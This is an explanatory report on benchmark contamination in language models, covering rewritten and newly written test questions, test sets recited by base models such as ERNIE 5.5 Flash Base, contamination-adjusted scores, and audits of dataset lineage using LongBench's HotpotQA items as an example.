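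But fidelity also falls when a model is inconsistent. Shuffling the answer choices doesn't change a question's content, yet fidelity on MMLU was only 0.81. Resistance has a similar problem, because fine-tuning changes some answers for reasons other than memorisation. After mild contamination with GSM8K, Vicuna-7B got wrong 22% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning a control model in the same way on unrelated questions would show how many changes to expect without contamination.

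Translating RepliQA into Chinese seems to be an exception to the trade-off, with more than 0.96 on both criteria, because clean models could answer almost none of its questions. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, so it scored at most 7.1% before. Sun and colleagues' prompt contains the question and any answer choices, so the models apparently had to answer without RepliQA's documents. A clean model that fails in both English and Chinese automatically gets a high fidelity score.

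To address this problem, Hou and colleagues group questions by how often the clean model solves them and weight each group equally. A repair that makes a model fail every question then no longer looks good just because the clean model also fails most of them.

The high resistance still shows that the contaminated models, which had learned invented facts in English, mostly could not use them in Chinese. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on a Chinese translation of MMLU greatly raised the English score, although that training was more intensive.

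Sun and colleagues' design would suit a test of counterfactual rewriting of long documents, which they did not study. Researchers could run a clean model on HotpotQA before and after LastingBench's changes to measure how much harder the new text is, then contaminate the model with the original items and test it on the rewritten ones. This would separate the effect of harder text from the effect of contamination, which LastingBench's scores combine.

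### Writing new questions

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed LongBench, used only new questions in *LongBench v2*. The benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. The team recruited 97 people who had university degrees or were studying for them. These contributors uploaded documents they had read or used and wrote questions about them.

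Each question went through two reviews. If three language models all answered it correctly, the writer had to make it harder. An expert then tried to answer it using a search tool, and sent it back if the question was flawed, the reference answer was wrong, or the expert solved it within three minutes. Writers earned 100 yuan for an accepted question, plus bonuses for length and difficulty.

The whole set took more than two months to build and cost 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or about 200 yuan per question. Sun and colleagues cite GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions that cost over $120,000, or about ten times as much per question.

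The new questions left models less able to answer from memory, as this comparison of accuracy shows. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 33.1 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 25.8 |

Most of the closed-book scores are close to chance, but GPT-4o's is about four standard errors above it. Assuming it guessed at random on the rest, GPT-4o could answer about 11% of the questions without the documents and 33% with them. On questions about a single document, it scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. Bai, Tu and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included some of the novels, other documents and code. Some wrong answer choices may also have been easy to rule out.

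New questions therefore remove the overlap inherited from older questions and answers, but not overlap in the source texts. For one task, Bai, Tu and colleagues also replaced the names in a network of facts so that models could not recognise them. In a check of 70 questions, they could not find the answers to 67 within 15 minutes of searching the internet. New questions protect against contamination only until copies of the benchmark spread, and Hou and colleagues object to rebuilt datasets in general because they can leak again.

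### Publishing a benchmark without its text

In 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed that developers try to prevent this second leak by publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. They argue that keeping a benchmark private makes results hard to verify, and that constantly replacing its questions makes progress hard to track.

The idea relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token and stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. To start writing an answer, it needs only this cache and the last token's state just before the final layer. Ordinary pretraining, by contrast, requires the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it.

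A developer would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the cache and the final token's state instead of the question's text. The reference answers would remain readable. Anyone testing a different model would convert the cache and state into that model's internal format, have it generate an answer, and compare that answer with the reference.

Publishing questions as numbers instead of text works only if recovering the questions from the numbers is impractical, the model answers as it would from the text, and the numbers can be converted for other models. Researchers have recovered input text from caches, although the attacks work less well on many newer designs. Outsiders cannot read the questions to check their quality. The evidence for conversion comes from related techniques, such as connecting the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another,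 and not from a benchmark published this way.

The claim that models cannot learn from the data also seems too strong. It is plausible when a web crawler collects the files by accident, but the proposal offers little protection against deliberate cheating. If a model can generate an answer from the cache, a developer can calculate the probability of the published answer and adjust the model to raise that probability.

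Storage is a particular problem for long documents. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At 1.3 tokens per word, LongBench's 200 HotpotQA items would need about 1.2 terabytes. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues' conference poster, keeping 12% of the cache preserves performance, which would reduce the total to about 140 gigabytes. Their lower estimate of 350 megabytes per 100,000 tokens corresponds to keeping only 0.7%. Discarding that much could change results on tests where a model must find one detail in a long text.

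The method does not work for models with other designs, and it suits conversations and agent tasks poorly because their inputs depend on what the model has already done. Composite benchmarks have a more basic problem, because publishing old questions again in an unreadable form would not remove the existing copies from training data. HotpotQA's questions and answers, for example, have been public since 2018.

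## Test sets recited by base models, 2026

Some language models can write out old public test sets almost in full. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks. They found that one model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could reproduce 96.3% of HumanEval and 85.4% of OpenBookQA with the reference answers.

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, before its developer fine-tunes it to follow instructions. Researchers use public base models as a common starting point for comparing fine-tuning methods. In *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the Chinese company Baidu offers its model for this purpose and calls it "a clean research baseline". "Clean" here means the model has had no training after pretraining, not that its pretraining data contain no test items.

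### The continuation test

Because a base model has learned only to continue text, researchers usually test it with a few-shot prompt of several solved examples followed by a new question in the same format. After answering, the model tends to write another question and answer, and evaluation software normally stops it at that point. Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rules and let each model write until it reached a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark. They then compared the questions it had written with the benchmark's test items, excluding any already in the prompt.

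OpenBookQA is a set of 500 multiple-choice questions on elementary science. In one run, ERNIE received five solved examples and a question about saving money for a holiday. It answered correctly and then wrote a question about where fog is most likely, with four options (a marsh, a tundra, the plains and a desert) and the correct answer. This question is also in the test set, and no part of it was in the prompt. ERNIE continued writing items in test-set order, and 14 of the next 15 matched the originals completely.

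One run recovers only a few items, but Qin and colleagues used every test question as a prompt, so the continuations together can cover most of a test set. The recitation rate is the fraction of items in the test set that a model wrote out at least once.

A continuation counts as a match only if it contains the whole question, any options or passage that belong to it, and the reference answer. The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing but accepts no paraphrases. For each of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, the model must reproduce the task description and the reference program, not just a program that solves the task.

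### Why recitation is strong evidence

Researchers who cannot search the training data for matching n-grams often measure loss, which is how poorly a model predicts the text of a test set. Loss can be low because the model trained on the text or because the text is simple or formulaic. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 13 models with known training data. A dataset from the training data had lower loss than an unseen one in 75.7% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

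Zawalski and colleagues' method, CoDeC, places another item from the same dataset before each test item and counts how often this makes the model less confident about the test item's text. It separated datasets that were in the training data from those that were not almost perfectly (99.9%). But they warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on closely related data also produces a high score. A model that they fine-tuned on MMLU questions also got a high contamination score on MMLU questions it had never seen.

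Other researchers give a model the first half of a test question and check whether it writes the second half. The first half may contain enough clues for a capable model to guess the rest.

In the continuation test, the model has to produce the whole item without such clues. ERNIE reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of HumanEval's task descriptions. A model could not learn the order of the items from web pages that quote single questions, so ERNIE probably trained on copies of the test files.

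Baidu may have included these test items unintentionally, since anyone can upload a test file to a public code repository. A Chinese trade report, 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), lists web pages and code repositories among the main sources of ERNIE's 33.5 trillion training tokens. It describes quality filters but does not mention removing test items.

A model that doesn't recite a test set may still have trained on it, as Qin and colleagues also point out. It may continue with a question of its own, change one word, or reach the token limit. The limit seems to matter a good deal. ERNIE wrote out the question text of 25.4% of MBPP with a limit of 256 tokens, and 44.7% of MBPP+, which reuses MBPP's questions, with a limit of 1,024.

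### Results for four models

The other three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. The table gives recitation rates in per cent for nine of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
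| GPQA-Main | 448 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MBPP | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 17,944 | 0.3 | <0.1 | 0.3 | <0.1 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The DeepSeek and Hy3 models have low rates but are probably contaminated too. DeepSeek recited 15 HumanEval tasks and Hy3 recited 11, each with its reference program.

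WinoGrande's rates are similar for all four models because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one sentence, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always gets the easier cases. In the other, "easier" becomes "harder". A model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having trained on it, so Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

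The DROP figures probably need the same caution, although Qin and colleagues make no exception for them. DROP has several questions about each passage, and the prompt already contains the passage. A model can copy the passage and add an obvious question, such as who scored first in a football match, which may be another test item. ERNIE has the lowest rate of the four models on DROP, which would be odd if the rates mainly measured memory.

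The low rates on TriviaQA do not rule out contamination. A model could have learned many of the questions from trivia websites without learning their order in the test file, so it would not be able to continue from one question to the next. All four models answered between 84% and 89% of TriviaQA's questions without any documents, but the continuation test cannot show whether they remembered the questions.

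### Undercounting in derived benchmarks

Two of the 20 benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, reuse the questions from two others, HumanEval and MBPP, but run the model's code against more tests. A third, MMLU-Pro, takes some of its questions from MMLU. ERNIE's rates under looser matching rules show that the strict rule misses most of the overlap these three inherit.

| Benchmark | Question only | Question with options or examples | Question, options or examples, and answer |
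|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| MBPP | 25.4% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| MBPP+ | 44.7% | 35.4% | 7.4% |
| MMLU | 11.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

ERNIE wrote out 162 of HumanEval+'s 164 task descriptions, but only 10 together with the benchmark's reference program. HumanEval+ has its own reference programs, and ERNIE probably recited those of HumanEval instead. The rule compares a continuation only with the benchmark under test, so the older programs do not count as matches. MiMo's rate on HumanEval+ falls in the same way, from 72.0% for the task description alone to 7.9% for the description and program together.

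ERNIE has memorised the HumanEval tasks with working solutions, and HumanEval+ reuses those tasks with extra tests. The memorised solutions will often pass the extra tests too, so HumanEval+ is more contaminated than it appears here. ERNIE scored 100 on HumanEval and 84.8 on HumanEval+. Some of that difference may come from recalled programs that fail the extra tests, though the other three models also scored lower on HumanEval+.

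MMLU questions have four options and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, so an MMLU-Pro question recited with its original four options does not count. ERNIE reproduced the question text of about 565 MMLU-Pro items, but only about 50 with all the options and the answer. Some of the 565 may be stock phrases that match by chance, but probably only a small part, because the other models reproduced the question text of just 0.2% to 0.6% of items. It is a plausible guess that ERNIE recited many of the questions with MMLU's options, but Qin and colleagues did not check this.

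The undercount would be worse in a benchmark that lengthens its source texts. A model that recited a HotpotQA question with its ten original paragraphs and its answer would not match LongBench's version under the strict rule, because it would have to reproduce some 9,000 words of context. LongBench's HotpotQA questions could therefore register 0% even if the model had memorised all of them.

An auditor can avoid most of this by also comparing the continuations with the source datasets and marking every item derived from a recited one. HumanEval and HumanEval+ share the same 164 tasks, so the 158 that ERNIE recited in HumanEval could also be marked in HumanEval+.

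### BBH and AGIEval

BBH collects 27 difficult tasks from the larger BIG-bench, and the English part of AGIEval combines ten sets of exam questions. ERNIE's recitation rates are 2.0% on BBH and 3.8% on AGIEval. The DeepSeek model has the highest rate of the four models on BBH, 3.9%, although it recited little on the other benchmarks.

Most of DeepSeek's BBH matches may be coincidences. It wrote out 7.6% of the questions but gave the right answer to only about half of those. When ERNIE wrote out an OpenBookQA question with its options, the right answer followed more than 99% of the time. Some BBH tasks use templates, such as lists of objects to count, and several allow only two answers. A model that imitates the template may sometimes produce a real test question, and would then have to work out or guess the answer.

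On AGIEval, the right answer nearly always followed the question, which looks more like memorization. But the rate for the whole benchmark could be low even if one part were badly affected. ERNIE's 3.8% is about 146 items, and the ten sets average 385 items each. If all 146 came from one set of average size, the model would have recited more than a third of it. Separate rates for each source dataset would show whether that happened.

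### Marking recited items wrong

To find out how much the scores depend on recited items, Qin and colleagues calculate what they call an Anti-Hack score. They take the results of an ordinary test run, mark every recited item wrong and keep the total number of items the same:

adjusted score = correct answers to items not recited / all items

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval tasks but recited 158 of them. Only the other six count, so its score falls from 100% to 3.66% (6/164).

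In the inflation formula, this adjustment removes *ce*, the whole contribution of the exposed items, whereas the true inflation is *c*(*e* − *u*). The adjustment is therefore correct only if ERNIE could have solved none of the 158 tasks without having seen them. It is a conservative way to award credit but a poor estimate of ability, since the DeepSeek and Hy3 models solved 76% and 89% of HumanEval while reciting little of it. If ERNIE could have solved the recited tasks at those rates without having seen them, the inflation would be between 11 and 23 points.

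Leaving out the 158 tasks gives a score of 100 (6/6), which is no more useful, because a model that can solve only 61% of such tasks would get all six right about once in 20 attempts. ERNIE may also have trained on those six tasks without reciting them.

The two calculations can be compared for other benchmarks. The last column follows from the published scores and recitation rates.

| Benchmark | Items not recited by ERNIE | Original score | Recited items marked wrong | Recited items left out |
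|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 6 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 73 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | about 263 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 293 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 |

GPQA-Main gives the clearest sign of inflation. ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 recited questions correctly (76%) but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 47.5 and 50.9 on the full set, so ERNIE's lead disappears without the recited items. If we use the 50% in place of *u*, the inflation is 0.346 × (76.1 − 50.2), or about nine points, whereas the adjusted score subtracts 26 points.

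ERNIE also got 37 of the recited GPQA questions wrong, even though it had written out each one with the correct answer in the continuation test. A model can evidently store an item without using it to answer the question, as Magar and Schwartz found with planted film-review labels.

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did about equally well on recited and unrecited items. The questions may have been easy for it anyway, since DeepSeek scored 95.8 without reciting any. Or ERNIE may have trained on the whole test file, including the 73 items it didn't recite. If so, leaving out only the recited items would hide the inflation in its score.

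The adjusted score can also be too high, because it gives full credit for exposed items that the test fails to detect. ERNIE's adjusted score is 3.7 on HumanEval but 78.7 on HumanEval+, which has the same tasks. If the 158 tasks recited from HumanEval were also counted as exposed in HumanEval+, its score there would be at most 3.7, and its average over the 20 benchmarks would fall by a further 3.75 points.

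### The change in ranking

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. The table shows the averages over all 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Adjusted, full match | Adjusted, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3 | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

These averages include the deductions for WinoGrande, although Qin and colleagues do not consider its matches leakage. WinoGrande accounts for about half a point of each model's loss, which is roughly a third of the total for Hy3 and DeepSeek but a small part of ERNIE's 16.6 points.

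The reversal depends on giving no credit for recited items. Excluding them instead lowers ERNIE's average by only about one point and leaves it in first place, about four points ahead of MiMo. That result is too favourable to ERNIE, for the same reasons as on OpenBookQA and HumanEval+.

A rougher comparison avoids both calculations by using only the seven benchmarks on which no model recited more than 0.5% of the items: TriviaQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and SuperGPQA. ERNIE averages 83.9 on these, Hy3 82.0, MiMo 80.1 and DeepSeek 77.6. ERNIE leads Hy3 by 1.9 points, compared with 5.3 on all 20 benchmarks. Some of the seven may still be contaminated, and MMLU-Pro probably is. But the scores suggest that ERNIE is a strong model whose lead was exaggerated, rather than the weakest of the four.

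Baidu's own results had also put ERNIE ahead of the same three models, according to 智东西. Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Baidu released the weights of another model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on 24 November 2026. Qin and colleagues tested only the base model.

When researchers fine-tune ERNIE's base model and test it on HumanEval or GSM8K, a higher score could come from a better training method or from easier access to memorised answers, because fine-tuning can revive the effect of earlier exposure to the benchmark. Qin and colleagues want developers to publish decontamination reports and contamination-adjusted scores with their base models.

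## Auditing where a benchmark's data came from, 2018 to 2026

Before developers can remove a benchmark's items from training data, or report that they were there, they need to know which older datasets the items came from. For example, a search for LongBench's 9,000-word HotpotQA items would miss a web page that contains only the original question and answer. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several kinds of records that could help, but none alone yet lets an auditor trace an item from its first publication to the latest benchmark that reuses it.

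### Records of datasets, contamination and scores

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, standardized documents that publishers would release with their datasets and could use to explain where the items came from. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that datasheets do not cover contamination. Whether a model has trained on the items depends on the model, which often does not exist yet when the publisher writes the datasheet. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more practical problem: developers have never widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand.

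In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collaboration, published a large audit of the licensing and attribution of existing datasets, which cover what others may do with a dataset and whom they should credit. This information can help an auditor identify a dataset's original publisher, but a dataset with a valid licence can still contain another dataset's test items.

Sainz and colleagues describe a register of data contamination. Each entry names a training corpus or a model, an evaluation dataset, and the percentage of that dataset's training, validation and test splits that the contributor believes is contaminated. Contributors also state whether they searched the training text or tested the model's outputs, and link to their evidence. By 23 June 2024, 23 people had submitted 566 entries.

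The published totals are inconsistent. The abstract gives 91 contaminated sources, but the main text gives 42 sources (corpora and models) and 91 evaluation datasets. The main text also divides the 566 entries into 432 reports of contamination and 144 reports of no contamination, which add up to 576.

The register covers only what people chose to submit. Of the 16 older datasets in LongBench, the 2024 report lists just two, TriviaQA and SAMSum. HotpotQA is absent, which means nobody had submitted a finding about it, not that anyone had found it clean. Entries also have no field for a dataset's ancestors or descendants, so LongBench users have to know the names of its source datasets and look up each one.

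An Evaluation Card describes a score. Reuel and colleagues produce the cards automatically by combining descriptions of benchmarks, logs of test runs and basic facts about models. They had processed about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks by mid-2026. Each score gets a path with five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH leads to MATH-500, as run by the company Artificial Analysis, then to a subset called advanced-math, and finally to accuracy as the measure. ("Split" here means a subset such as algebra, and not a training or test part.)

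These paths show which parts of a composite benchmark an average came from, but they do not continue back to the source datasets. A free-text field holds the origin of a benchmark's items, so software cannot easily trace it. The test log format has fields for the training, validation or test label and for the identifiers of the items used, but both are optional.

Most cards are also nearly empty. The median benchmark has the equivalent of three of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues look for, or 10.7%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description, the part that contains the data-source field. A language model writes these descriptions from papers and dataset pages, and a second program checks them against the same documents. If a benchmark paper names the wrong split, the card will probably repeat the mistake.

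### How often developers reuse benchmark data

Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed took at least some items from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% used another benchmark as their only source. Reuse was almost as common as writing new items by hand (43.3%).

The share among all published benchmarks may be higher, because the reviewers excluded papers that only repackaged earlier benchmarks or combined them with minimal changes. The percentages are also approximate. For the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance (kappa) averaged only 0.524 across all questions.

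The paper describes its second figure, 38.2%, in two ways. In the results, it is the share of benchmarks that used human exams and other existing sources, separate from the 42.6% that reused benchmarks. In the recommendations, it is the share that reused "data from previous benchmarks or human exams". If the 42.6% is correct, the second description must be wrong, because the share that reused benchmarks or exams can't be smaller than the share that reused benchmarks. The 42.6% is therefore the figure to cite for reuse.

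Bean and colleagues ask developers who reuse a dataset to do four things:

- document that the benchmark adapts earlier work
- analyse the strengths and limitations of that work
- compare scores on the new benchmark with scores on the original
- explain each change and how it makes the benchmark a better measure

LongBench meets some of these requirements. Bai and colleagues name every source dataset and describe how they changed it, but they do not report scores on HotpotQA's original ten-paragraph version. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of a model's difficulty comes from the longer text.

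A separate contamination checklist for developers includes testing for contamination, keeping some items secret, and finding out whether the source materials are in common training corpora. An audit of a composite benchmark also needs to identify the split each item came from, check for duplicates between source datasets, and report separate scores for each source, but neither list includes these steps.

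### Building a lineage graph

Training datasets have ancestors too, and a test item can pass from one to the next. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, built a lineage graph of datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. They started with 83 popular datasets for mathematics, programming, science and general instructions, and had language models from OpenAI and Google trace the sources of each in four steps:

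1. **Check the dataset.** The program skips any dataset it has already processed and confirms that the dataset is on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. It takes the upload date or the date of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier, as the release date.
2. **Collect the documentation.** One model goes through the dataset's description page for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Others download these and strip out irrelevant material.
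3. **Extract the sources.** Further models list the datasets that went into this one, leaving out any that its developers used only for testing or comparison. For every source they record how the developers used it, the supporting passage, and a level of confidence.
4. **Merge the results and repeat.** Another model removes duplicate records, matches informal names to Hugging Face's identifiers, and deletes any link whose source is newer than its supposed descendant. People check the links with low confidence. Each newly found source then goes through the same four steps.

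Each branch of the search ended at a dataset that had no known sources or came out before 2020. Li and colleagues reached 430 datasets, connected by 971 links, from the 83 starting points.

They then used the graph to look for benchmarks that had become training data. One is Omni-MATH, a set of 4,406 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The developers of two training sets, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, included it directly. The first contains 79.48% of the problems and the second 57.97%. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, does not list Omni-MATH as a source, but it draws on both of the others and contains 37.95% of the problems. Another training set, Skywork-OR1-RL-Data, contains the highest share, 96.80%.

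The graph alone cannot produce these percentages. Li and colleagues calculated them afterwards by searching each training set for exact copies of the test items. The counts show how the overlap shrinks along a path:

| Test set | First training set | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepScaleR, 79.5% | Caco-1.3M, 38.0% | – |
| Omni-MATH | Big-Math, 58.0% | AM-Thinking-v1, 28.9% | – |
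| TheoremQA | Open-Platypus, 70.6% | OpenHermes-2.5, 62.3% | AM-Thinking-v1, 46.4% |
| TheoremQA | MathInstruct, 67.0% | OpenThoughts2-1M, 8.9% | – |
| SciBench | Open-Platypus, 76.2% | OpenHermes-2.5, 66.1% | – |

Caco-1.3M has 1,672 exact copies of Omni-MATH problems, fewer than half of the 3,502 in DeepScaleR alone. Caco-1.3M's developers may have dropped the rest or reworded them. If they reworded them, the true overlap is larger than 37.95%.

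Li and colleagues report contamination in 19 datasets, but their detailed list contains only 15 different training sets. Each of the list's 19 rows pairs a training set with a benchmark, and some training sets appear in more than one row.

### Ancestry compared with text matching

Li and colleagues claim two main advantages for lineage graphs. The first is that a documented link between two datasets remains however much the items are rewritten, while text matching often misses rewritten items. The second is that comparing two lists of ancestors takes much less work than comparing millions of items. Both claims are plausible, but Li and colleagues do not test the first, since all their contamination rates come from exact matching.

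The weakness of ancestry tracing is that it relies on documentation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover a source if a dataset's developers forgot to mention it or concealed it. They do not estimate how many links are missing or wrong, but their figures contain signs of gaps.

Both reported paths from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT run through Light-R1-SFTData, which has 122 exact matches with Omni-MATH. Fast-Math-R1-SFT has 214, so at least 92 of its matches do not correspond to an exact match in Light-R1-SFTData. Those problems may have been there with different formatting, or they may have come by another route. Fast-Math-R1-SFT also draws on OpenR1-Math-220k, which could contain the same Olympiad problems without anyone having copied them from Omni-MATH. A graph of datasets would not show this shared source, because it does not include the competitions where the problems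 first appeared.

The prompt collection P3 is another example. Sanh and colleagues counted 177 datasets in it, but the graph has 54 links into it. The copy on Hugging Face may cover fewer datasets than the full collection, but an auditor who relied on the graph could still miss some sources.

The graph can also show a path between two datasets when no test items passed from one to the other. It has a path from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR to the LIMO dataset, but LIMO is not among the training sets with a reported contamination rate. LIMO's developers may have selected none of the Omni-MATH problems.

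The links connect whole datasets and do not specify splits. GSM8K, for example, has 14 direct descendants in the graph, but the graph does not show whether their developers used its training split, as intended, or its test split.

Records of where data came from are even less informative for pretraining data. A developer may truthfully document that it trained a model on web pages from Common Crawl, but finding out whether any of those pages contained HotpotQA requires searching their text.

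A good graph does not prevent contamination by itself. Li and colleagues used theirs to assemble a varied training set of 570,000 instructions from 31 datasets with no known ancestors. The datasets include WebQuestions, which has its own test split, and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 1983 to 2024, which other developers use as test questions. The procedure they describe removes duplicates but has no step for removing benchmark items.

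The two methods are most useful together. An auditor can use ancestry to decide which datasets to search and what form the items might take there, then use text matching to count copies. Neither method counts paraphrases, so people still have to read likely pairs to count those.

### An audit in seven steps

An auditor can combine these records and checks in the following order:

1. List the benchmark's source datasets, including the sources of those sources.
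2. Find out when each source dataset first came out and which split the items belong to.
3. Record every change to the question, answer, text and scoring.
4. Look for duplicates between the source datasets.
5. Search open training corpora for both the original and the altered items.
6. Test models without the documents.
7. Report a separate score for each source dataset.

LongBench's HotpotQA items show what each step involves and how much the published papers leave open.

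An audit of LongBench's sources starts with the 16 older datasets that it reuses or adapts. It should also cover where those datasets got their text, which for HotpotQA is Wikipedia. Some of LongBench's new parts need the same check, since the Chinese passage-retrieval task takes its passages from C4.

Bai and colleagues write that they took their items from test sets, but HotpotQA's official test answers are secret, so the HotpotQA items probably came from the public validation split.

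An auditor can check which HotpotQA files contain LongBench's 200 HotpotQA questions by downloading both datasets, removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and searching for each question in HotpotQA's training, validation and test files. Comparing the questions is safer than comparing item identifiers, which a benchmark developer may have replaced.

If all 200 questions are in the validation file, the audit record should read "validation, answers public since 2018", even if the paper describes them differently. Any question in the training file is a more serious problem, because a developer who legitimately fine-tuned a model on HotpotQA will have trained it on a LongBench item. If a question is only in the official test file, the auditor needs to find out where LongBench's answer came from.

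The auditor should run the same check on the 300 HotpotQA questions in LongBench-E, which Bai and colleagues drew separately. The auditor should also look for all these questions in KILT's training file, because P3 took its copy of HotpotQA from KILT, and whoever repackages a dataset can split it differently.

The record of alterations starts with LongBench's longer context. The auditor can confirm that the answers are unchanged by comparing them with the matching items from the previous step. Bai and colleagues do not date their copy of Wikipedia. This matters because editors may have changed an article after 2018 so that it no longer supports the old answer, or now gives the whole answer in one place.

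An audit should also record changes to the test conditions. LongBench's prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer, both before and after the passages, and the software stops the output after 32 tokens. A model that begins with a long explanation could be cut off before it reaches the answer. Without a record of these conditions, anyone comparing LongBench results with older HotpotQA results could mistake the effect of the cutoff for a difference in reading ability.

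2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue also consist of questions about Wikipedia articles, so some of their items may ask about the same facts as HotpotQA's. Li and colleagues looked for duplicates between training datasets by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the full text of each item. In one dataset, open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the items were redundant because its developers had included both Alpaca and an older dataset that Alpaca builds on. Comparing hashes is fast but finds only exact copies, so it would have missed all the repeated questions in Natural Questions.

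Searching by meaning and having people judge the results would catch more. If the auditor retrieves the seven most similar questions for each of the 200 HotpotQA items, as Krishna and colleagues did for ELI5, people must read 1,400 pairs. The auditor should also search HotpotQA's own training split this way, which adds another 1,400 pairs.

LongBench and LongBench-E may also overlap. If Bai and colleagues drew both sets independently from the 7,405 questions in the validation split, about eight questions would be in both (200 × 300 / 7,405). These would hardly affect the scores, but the auditor should still list them so that nobody counts them as separate evidence.

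Four public corpora, C4, RedPajama-V2, the Pile and OSCAR, have the most entries in the contamination register. C4's text dates from April 2019, so it could contain HotpotQA's questions but not LongBench's later versions of them. The search therefore has to cover the questions in their original form.

Sainz and colleagues list several matching rules researchers have used, including runs of 13 words, strings of 50 characters, and the full text of an item. All of them can miss copies of short questions. A 12-word question has no run of 13 words, and a full-text search misses a copy with one changed letter. Applying two rules takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

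The auditor should count separately the cases where the question appears with its answer, the question appears alone, and the supporting passage appears alone. Searching for the answer alone is useless, since a word like "Malfunkshun" appears on every page about the band.

This step should also cover collections of fine-tuning data. P3 and Flan 2022 both contain HotpotQA, and an auditor can search them directly to see which of the 200 questions they include.

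Bai and colleagues have already run closed-book baselines, which withhold the passages, on three models. An auditor can learn more by adding two conditions. One replaces the passages with random ones of the same length, so that the model still has to handle a long input. The other asks new questions about the same Wikipedia articles, to separate memorised questions from knowledge of Wikipedia.

All the runs have to use the same settings. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they collected were reported without at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. These settings can change scores substantially. On MMLU-Pro, QwQ-32B has a score of 76.4 from one organisation and 12.0 from another.

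The LongBench paper reports a score for each dataset, so readers can already look at HotpotQA alone. An audit would add separate scores for the items found in training text and for the rest, each with a margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

With 200 items, the margins of error are wide. Suppose the search finds 60 of them in a model's training data, and the model correctly answers about half of those and half of the other 140. If exposure had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of up to 15 points between the two groups in 19 out of 20 cases, so a gap smaller than that would not show whether exposure helped. Testing the model on all 7,405 validation questions, lengthened in the same way, would narrow the margins but take far more computing time.

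The auditor should publish the original score alongside any score that gives no credit for exposed items, like the adjusted scores for base models.

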